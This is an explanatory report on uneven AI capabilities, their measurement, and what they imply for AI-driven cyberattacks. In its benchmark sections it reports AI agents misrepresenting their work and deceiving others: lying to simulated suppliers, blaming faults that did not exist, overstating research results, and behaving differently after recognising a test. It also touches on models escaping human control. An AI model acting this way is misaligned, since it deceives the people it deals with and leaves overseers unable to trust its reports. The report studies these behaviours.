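# Jagged AI capabilities and cyber risk: expert-level skill, failures on simple multi-step work, and when AI-driven attacks become practical

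## What jagged capability means and what a cyberattack involves

Large AI models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, often ones that people find easy. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Later that month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasted such feats with a question about a picture of coffee mugs. When asked how many of the mugs in front had no steam rising from them, models from more than one company failed to give the correct answer, four.

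This pattern is a jagged capability profile, a set of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the human one, so that a model may succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that people's abilities are uneven too. They therefore compare a model with the average of a group of people and count it as smooth if its peaks and dips match the group's. A model that was worse than people at everything by the same margin would also be smooth, because jaggedness describes the shape of the profile, not its height. The paper proposes a single number for jaggedness, the jaggedness index.

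In humans, one skill often predicts ability at similar skills, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this does not hold for AI. A security team that hires someone who can find unknown flaws in software can assume that person will also notice when a password has stopped working. If the team used an AI model instead, it would have to test for both abilities.

### Where the term comes from

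Researchers observed that AI capabilities were uneven before anyone called them "jagged". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers needed relatively little calculation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for low-level perception. Morris and colleagues trace the idea from Moravec to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

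The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Some consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch, in 18 smaller tasks that suited GPT-4. On this work, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The remaining consultants got a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and solving it required comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants solved it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

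The researchers called the boundary between helpful and harmful use a "jagged technology frontier" because tasks that seemed about equally difficult could fall on either side of it. They built the failing case on purpose, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist and that professionals can miss them, but not how common they are. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the idea has lasted better than the numbers. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) marked the paper's publication in *Organization Science* in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper.

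In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner credits the term to Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, and its spread to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. Toner gives the example of the best models of late 2024, which correctly answered roughly half the questions on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, but struggled to tell whether two drawn lines crossed once or twice. Toner also warns that AI's strong abilities can cause a great deal of disruption while its weak ones lag, so expecting AI to stay jagged doesn't mean expecting it to be harmless or slow.

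By early 2026, official documents were using the word "jagged". The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its summary calls AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems can answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science and write working code, yet struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. The report's evidence stops before December 2025, which matters a good deal for the finding about recovering from errors.

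### Three kinds of unevenness

People use "jagged" for at least three things that can occur separately: differences in performance between kinds of task, between short and long tasks, and between repeated tries at the same task.

The coffee mugs illustrate differences between kinds of task. Kelly and colleagues gave elementary questions to people and to 18 models, and found that the order of difficulty was roughly reversed between the two groups. People were most accurate on questions about images (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%), while models scored 83% on images and 98% on mathematics and rules. People answered a larger pool of questions than the models did, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The researchers had also kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail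 in everyday use.

The same unevenness appears within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November 2026 and subtitled "the jagged frontier", describes how AI was speeding up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's systems completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Within that average, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users.

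A model that can do every step of a long task may still fail to finish it, because it loses track of what it has done or meets something unexpected partway through. Bengio and colleagues mention a website's pop-up advertisement that derailed an entire task. They also report that the best systems of late 2025 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a human professional just over two hours, and reached 80% only on tasks that take about 25 minutes. This difference can arise even if the longer tasks don't require rarer knowledge.

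Finally, a model may solve a problem on Monday and fail the identical problem on Tuesday. Two measures capture this. Any-try success is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, and every-try success is the chance of succeeding in all k. The two drift apart quickly. If a model succeeds on 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, then over four attempts

- any-try success is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%;
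- every-try success is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

Real models behave much like this. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in groups of four close variants and estimated how a model would do over 16 attempts, four at each variant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single attempt. It had a 99.3% chance of getting at least one of the 16 right, but a 63.0% chance of getting all 16 right. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 92.4% chance of getting all 16 right.

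In their data, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which points to something the model cannot do. The other half came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. It helps to keep these kinds of failure apart because more attempts would help only with the second.

Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench, a test that simulates customer service, and barely any on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. Larger models were often less consistent between runs than smaller ones, though better in most other respects.

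Which measure matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Any-try success matters to an attacker who can retry a thousand times unnoticed, but an attacker whose first mistake sets off an alarm needs something much closer to every-try success.

### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A model on its own takes in text or images and produces text, so it cannot open a file or visit a website. An agent is an AI model set up to act in repeated steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This repeats until the agent finishes the task, stops early or runs out of resources.

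The software around the model is called the scaffold. It gives the model tools, instructions, and often a memory, such as a file of notes it can consult later. Bengio and colleagues note reports that outside testers, using scaffolding, got stronger hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had measured. A poor test result may therefore reflect a poor scaffold, which makes it hard to prove that a model cannot do something.

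Toner describes an agent from 2025 that showed both skill and failure at simple work. AI Village, a public project, gave several models computers and the goal of selling merchandise online. Google's Gemini sold some, then wrote a blog post about technical faults that had supposedly held it back, including a "publish" button that did not respond. Only one of the faults was real. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place without detecting the mistake, which a person would probably have fixed by clicking again slightly to the left.

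Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, and evaluators use it as a measure of the computing used. An agent can use up its budget quickly because it typically rereads much of the record of its earlier steps before each new one. The attempt ends when the budget runs out, even if the agent was making progress.

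Models often do better when they reason at greater length. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 attempts right in 35.3% of question groups when it reasoned for an average of 32 tokens, and in 67.6% when it reasoned for 6,340. A statement such as "the model failed the test" is therefore incomplete without the scaffold and the token budget, since the same model might have passed with a larger budget.

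### The stages of an attack

Breaking into an organisation's network usually takes several stages. It starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker learns which of the organisation's machines are reachable from the internet, what software they run and perhaps who works there. The attacker then gains first access by getting into one machine, for example through a software flaw or a stolen password.

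That machine is the foothold, and it is often of limited use. A public web server or an employee's laptop may hold little of value, and the account the attacker controls may have few permissions. The attacker therefore tries to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator or another more powerful account. With those rights, the attacker can move between machines to reach the systems the attack is targeting. In the last stage, the attacker carries out the objective, which may be copying confidential data, locking files for ransom or shutting a system down.

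Bengio and colleagues describe a coarser version of this sequence, which they call the "cyberattack chain", and report that AI systems can already support attackers at several of its steps. Supporting a step is a much weaker capability than completing the chain, because each stage uses what the one before it produced. The attacker needs reconnaissance to know which flaw to look for, and a foothold to have an account whose privileges can be raised. A password found on one machine may open another several steps later, but only if the attacker still has it and remembers where it came from.

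Attackers also don't follow these steps in a strict order. They have to repeat reconnaissance from inside the network each time they reach a new machine, and many routes are dead ends. A human intruder who hits one goes back, checks which assumption was wrong and tries another way. An agent has to do the same from its own notes, possibly hundreds of commands after the mistake, with part of its token budget already used on the wrong route.

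All three kinds of unevenness therefore affect an attack at the same time. The stages require different skills, so weakness in one can block the rest. The full attack takes far longer than any single stage. Where people or software are monitoring the network, a clumsy attempt may alert them, so the attacker cannot count on unlimited tries. A model can be excellent at finding flaws in code, a short task with a clear answer, and still make no progress on the intrusion that a flaw makes possible.

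At the start of 2026, long attacks were a clear weakness of AI agents. Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not reliably carry out the long sequences of steps involved. Results from later tests on simulated networks have changed that assessment.

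## What current models do well and where they still fail

Mathematics is the clearest strength of current models. FrontierMath is a set of hard math problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its most difficult level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro roughly 75%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

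Models have also helped to prove new results, whereas the answers to those problems were already known. A formal proof dated 20 November 2026 covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form, which extends the statement to a family of related functions. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Kelly and colleagues mention it alongside AI-assisted and formally checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions.

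GPT-6 Astra was also one of the 18 models that took Humanity's First Exam, the test with the coffee mugs. On a single try, it answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, slightly below its score on research-level mathematics. The tests ran under different conditions, so the exact difference means little, but very few people would score similarly on both.

### Questions that people find easy

Kelly and colleagues collected AI mistakes that people had shared on social media and sorted them into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, reading text in a picture and following a formatting rule. They then wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, needed no expertise and would make a leading model look absurd if it answered incorrectly.

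Four people then answered each question without calculators, web searches or AI, usually in about a minute. The researchers kept the questions that at least three of the four got right, then threw out many that were ambiguous or had other faults. That left 136 questions covering 20 skills. They added three close variants of each, so the final test has 544 questions.

The five best models, three from OpenAI and two from Google, got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When all 16 attempts at a group of variants had to be right, their average score fell to 85.8%.

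The failures were hard to predict from a model's success on similar questions. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group of four questions, it usually failed only one and solved the other three every time. Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced 11.

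Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share at 72%. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). Many were near misses. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring problem.

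The 73% depends partly on the mix of questions, because 58% of them include an image. A comparison of reasoning effort is better evidence that perception is a separate weakness. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low reduced its every-try success on mathematics and rule-following from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Extra reasoning can catch a calculation error, but it probably helps much less when the model has misread the image.

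Some failures did not involve pictures. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a riddle and missed the detail that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Models also made 132 mistakes in simple text procedures, and in 42 of them the model worked out the correct result but wrote down a different one. The companies' small, cheap models made 111 of the 132 mistakes.

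The visual weakness is shrinking quickly. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models succeeded on all 16 attempts, and this table gives their results for two pairs of older and newer models.

| Model | Mathematics and rules | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
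| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on pictures as on language, though the margins of error are wide. Fable 5.2 doubled its predecessor's score on vision but still failed more than a third of the groups.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected questions in a way that was biased against models, but point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so nobody had picked the questions to defeat those models. This only partly answers the objection, because models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong, and a question that an earlier model got wrong is more likely than average to defeat its successor.

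However, the filter was fairly mild. A question passed if Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, got it wrong once, even if the other four models on the panel always got it right.

The selection also favoured the human participants. They answered 80.3% of the candidate questions correctly, and 90.8% of the 136 left after the researchers removed those people found hard. The five best models still beat that 90.8% on a single try, even though the questions were chosen because models fail them and people mostly answer them correctly. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 attempts right, and the participants had no calculators or copy-and-paste to help them avoid clerical errors.

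The exam suggests that the best models make mistakes in different places than people do, but it is poor evidence that they are less reliable than people at easy questions. A supervisor who checks an AI's work where a human colleague would make mistakes, such as in long deductions, will be checking the part that the model nearly always gets right.

### Long tasks

Testing whether a model can sustain work over many steps takes more than a single question. Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses, began building such a test in late 2024, when models were bad at carrying out several actions in sequence. In one early run, Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of the company's work.

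The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is much harder. An agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, haggle by email, set prices and restock the machine. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens.

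The best models complete the year with no sign of decline, and they use their tools as steadily at the end as at the start. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Breakdowns like the one that ended with a call to the FBI have largely disappeared among leading models.

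They are still not very good at running the business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra earned roughly a quarter of that. The $63,000 is a calculation, and no person has earned it in the simulation. Good runs differ from bad ones mostly in the price the agent pays for its stock, which depends on how well it bargains and chooses suppliers.

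Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, compared with $11,182 for the older Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, which the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) attributes to the model recognising the test and remembering details from the paper about it. It then treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as traps, and ordered in quantities too small to get wholesale prices. Some of this caution was justified, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers.

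The balances also reflect dishonesty as well as competence. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers, for example by inventing lower prices from a competitor. In one run, a new supplier matched a quote that Opus 5.5 had made up.

AI agents find it harder to win real customers than simulated ones. Technews reports that the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, but that a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café that Andon Labs handed over to agents in April 2026 were still losing money in September. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. By early December 2026, the 15 listed businesses had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so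 these results are better evidence of how hard it is to find customers than of whether the agents will eventually manage it.

#### Lost notes and unfinished work

Some apparent failures on long tasks come from the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent, because it can prevent the model from seeing its own earlier reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules an agent has to work out by acting. Its official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that when testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the default scaffold and 99.9%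 with OpenAI's own, which also preserves reasoning between steps.

Models often fail to finish long programming jobs, and better notes may not fix this. Google's Android Bench 2.0 has 30 app-development tasks. *Google's Android Bench 2.0 tests AI models on complex tasks* (Daws, 2026) describes each as several days' work. In September, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 28% of the tasks, although its attempts were 82.2% complete on average, according to the *Leaderboard Archive* (Android Developers, 2026). By 11 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solved 40%, with average completion of 80.9%, according to Android Developers. With so few tasks, the margin of error is large (24% to 56% for Sonnet), so the improvement may be partly luck.

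The gap between 80% complete and 40% passed is easier to trust because both models show a large gap. It could come from small errors that accumulate over a long task, or from tasks that each contain one or two requirements beyond the model's ability. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Its 240 projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

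*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent at the index's launch in October 2025 completed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) dates the rise to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher figure, 16.1%. Anthropic has since released two successors to Fable 5, so the figure is probably out of date.

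Part of the increase came from better scaffolds, which the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, gave the newer models. Each agent had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

The results suggest that length is not what makes a project hard for models. When the Center grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken, success did not fall as the jobs got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. The Center therefore chose not to describe the models by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. Agents could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished some coding and digital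 art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

How hard a task is for a model seems to depend far more on the type of work than on its length. Length may still matter within one type of work. A long programming job can be harder than a short one, even if both are easier for a model than transcribing a song by ear.

Many of these jobs require the agent to look at something, operate a program with a mouse and judge whether the result looks right. According to the Center, today's agents are weakest at these skills. One brief called for a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

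AI judges often missed failures that human judges caught. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, and it accepted their work about as often as people did. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but absolute success rates based only on an AI grader deserve some suspicion, particularly for new models that are good at making work look finished.

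Even a much higher automation rate would not mean that agents could fully replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and self-contained. Somebody else has already found the client, worked out what the client wants and written the brief.

### Open-ended research

Research has the same divide between doing a job and deciding what the job should be. OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Two studies from the summer and autumn of 2026 looked at what happens without that direction.

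*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents therefore could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers knew the subjects well enough to grade the results properly. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, further credit for experiments and full web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

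The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They got negative results too weak to mean much and presented them as findings.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest, so a lack of time or money probably explains little of their failure. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text, although they needed to change the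 experiments.

One failure does seem to result from the length of the task. The agents drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how many pages to write, and both papers broke the conference's rules.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, so a fault in the original set-up is less likely to explain them.

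Epoch AI used a stricter test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to invent a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The test measures how much the trained model improves, so the result doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment.

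GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This is worse than an ordinary failure for anyone who delegates such work, because a busy person often reads only the report.

The test compares the agents with a single successful method, which Epoch AI could choose only because it had worked. Most human attempts at a new training method presumably achieve much less, and nobody publishes those. A score of 15% therefore doesn't mean the agent was 15% as good as a typical researcher. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not fully match it.

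According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents at AI companies write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, but as of late November 2026 people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

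## Scoring how uneven a model is

GPT-6 Astra did far better on very hard mathematics than on long app-development tasks, but the gap between the two scores isn't a reliable measure of how uneven the model is. The tests differ in difficulty, and people might find the second one harder too. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed putting scores on a common scale by measuring how far each one is from human performance, then calculating how widely those distances vary.

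### From test scores to a single number

Evaluators first choose which tasks to test. A list of cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, has only ten to twenty entries, but a model that does well on a memory test may still fail at a job that needs memory. Practical skills, such as writing or coding, are easier to relate to work, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. Evaluators could also pick the tasks people use AI for, although these change as the technology does.

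Next, the evaluators choose a human baseline, which can be a representative sample of adults or a group of experts. Morris and colleagues suggest experts for questions about cybersecurity. The evaluators then convert each of the model's scores with this formula:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ is the human average, and σ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. The fraction gives the number of standard deviations between the model and the human average. The rest of the formula clips the result at a limit C, so that one extremely high score can't outweigh all the others. If C is 3, a model 50 standard deviations above the human average counts as 3.

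The resulting list of z′ values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of that list:

J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)²]

N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the z′ values. J is 0 if the model is ahead of people by the same amount on every task, or behind them by the same amount on every task. It reaches its maximum, C, if half the z′ values are +C and half are −C.

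Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem mathematics contest for strong high-school students. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver works out a rule from coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

| | Mathematics score | Mathematics z′ | Puzzle score | Puzzle z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
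| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z′ values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The paper leaves proper measurements of J to future research.

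### What a falling index shows

J fell by about 0.6 between the two models because the newer one improved by 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.30 on mathematics. Its average z′ rose from 0.49 to 1.38, so it became more even by getting better at its weaker task. The fall in J alone doesn't show this, because J would also have fallen if the model had become worse at mathematics.

Part of the fall may come from the contest's maximum score. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to a perfect 15, which gives a z′ of 2.50, while its puzzle score could still rise. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z′ values of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47, so it would still count as somewhat jagged.

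J can also fall while the relative pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares what a model knows to the supports of a bridge that sags between them. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long, dangerous ones. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The difference between them halves, but the person still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. The bridge is a theoretical illustration, not a measurement, but it explains how a model could become more reliable overall and still fail mostly in the same places.

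### How the choices affect the result

The human scores on the puzzles come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which tested people recruited online. The average of 64.2% counts puzzles solved within three attempts. On the first attempt, people averaged 47.8%. Using the first-attempt average as the baseline would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's J from 1.50 to 1.14, with no change in the model's answers.

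The standard deviation of 22.8 points is a more serious problem. LeGris and colleagues calculated it across the 400 puzzles, so it measures how much the puzzles vary in difficulty, but the formula requires a measure of how much people vary in ability. About a third of the participants solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, which suggests that the standard deviation between people is larger than 22.8 points. However, most participants tried no more than five puzzles, so luck explains some of the spread. If the right figure were 35 points, J would have dropped by 0.34 between the two Gemini models, not 0.6.

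The example also takes its mathematics baseline from students who do competitive mathematics and its puzzle baseline from ordinary internet users. Most adults would solve few of the contest problems, so a baseline of ordinary adults would probably put both models at the limit of 3 on mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, and it would not reflect the newer model's progress in mathematics.

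A change of baseline doesn't always matter this much. ARC-AGI-3, the later set of game-like puzzles, scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with a person. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers switched the baseline from the second-best human player to the median one and raised the maximum score for each level. Together, these changes increased scores by only half a percentage point.

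The choice of test can matter more than either. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on ARC-AGI-1, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, as The Decoder reported. The two tests use different scales, but a profile based on ARC-AGI-3 would have shown a deep weakness instead of a modest strength. That weakness would also have been short-lived, because GPT-6 Astra later did much better on the same puzzles.

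The clipping limit makes no difference in the worked example as long as C is above 2.29. It matters more as models outperform people by larger margins. When C is 3, a model 4 standard deviations above experts at finding software flaws and a successor 12 above both count as 3. A model that beat people by more than the limit on every task would have a J of 0, even if its margins were very different.

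Even with ideal data, J doesn't show which ability is weak. Suppose a model scores +2 on three of a profile's four tasks and −2 on the last. Its J is 1.73 whether the weakness is writing poetry or recovering from a failed command, though only the second is likely to stop a cyberattack. A model that scores −2 on three tasks and +2 on one also has a J of 1.73. Anyone judging whether a model can do a dangerous task therefore needs the full profile, and preferably a test of the task itself.

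*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a related method that avoids some of these problems. The method would test a model on ten mental faculties and report the percentage of people the model outperforms on each. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working under the same conditions as the model, which would remove the mismatch between students and internet users. Every estimate would also include its uncertainty. But good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including attention and learning, and the paper stresses that a profile can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

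### Inferring abilities from existing tests

A profile can also come from tests that models have already taken. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) profiles six models this way. The researchers began with 18 abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (the question doesn't need this ability) to 5 (it needs a very high level of it). Two AI models rated 19,535 existing test questions on these scales.

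The researchers dropped two abilities because the AI raters did not agree on them, and merged the other 16 into eight groups. They then used a statistical model to estimate each system's abilities from the questions it got right and wrong. In this model, success depends on how far each ability exceeds what the question requires, and the weakest relevant ability counts most. The table shows the estimates on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better.

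| Ability | Average of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Social understanding | 4.08 | 4.79 |
| Language | 4.02 | 5.03 |
| Combining information | 3.70 | 4.90 |
| Remembering events | 3.23 | 2.67 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 4.25 |
| Reasoning about causes and uses | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Tracking things out of sight | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Planning was the third-weakest ability on average, which fits the idea that models know a great deal but struggle to organise a long piece of work. However, planning scores differed widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best model scored 2.37. The other systems included small or old models such as GPT-4o mini, so the average is a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

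The ranking of abilities is also uncertain. Prunty and colleagues did not make the scales equivalent, so a level-4 planning question may be harder or easier than a level-4 language question. Most of the questions were text puzzles, few required long plans or tools, and the models had no scaffold. The researchers also did not test people, so these profiles can't be used to calculate J.

The two abilities they dropped were focusing on the task at hand and remembering to do what one had planned. Both seem important for an attack that takes hundreds of commands, but the profiles cover neither.

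### Two hypotheses about safety

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged model may be a specialist that needs people to fill its gaps, and so can't carry out a complex plan alone. That would make it less likely to escape human control than a smooth model. But they also warn that a model with superhuman coding skills and little awareness of context might cause serious accidents or be easier to misuse.

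There is good evidence that skill at the parts of a task does not guarantee success at the whole. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, found that agents often fail a task even when they get most of the steps right. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models in seven simulated businesses and scored the smaller goals separately from the whole task. At the largest workload, every model failed all the research and factory tasks. In logistics, Grok completed 83.3% of tasks and the other four models completed none.

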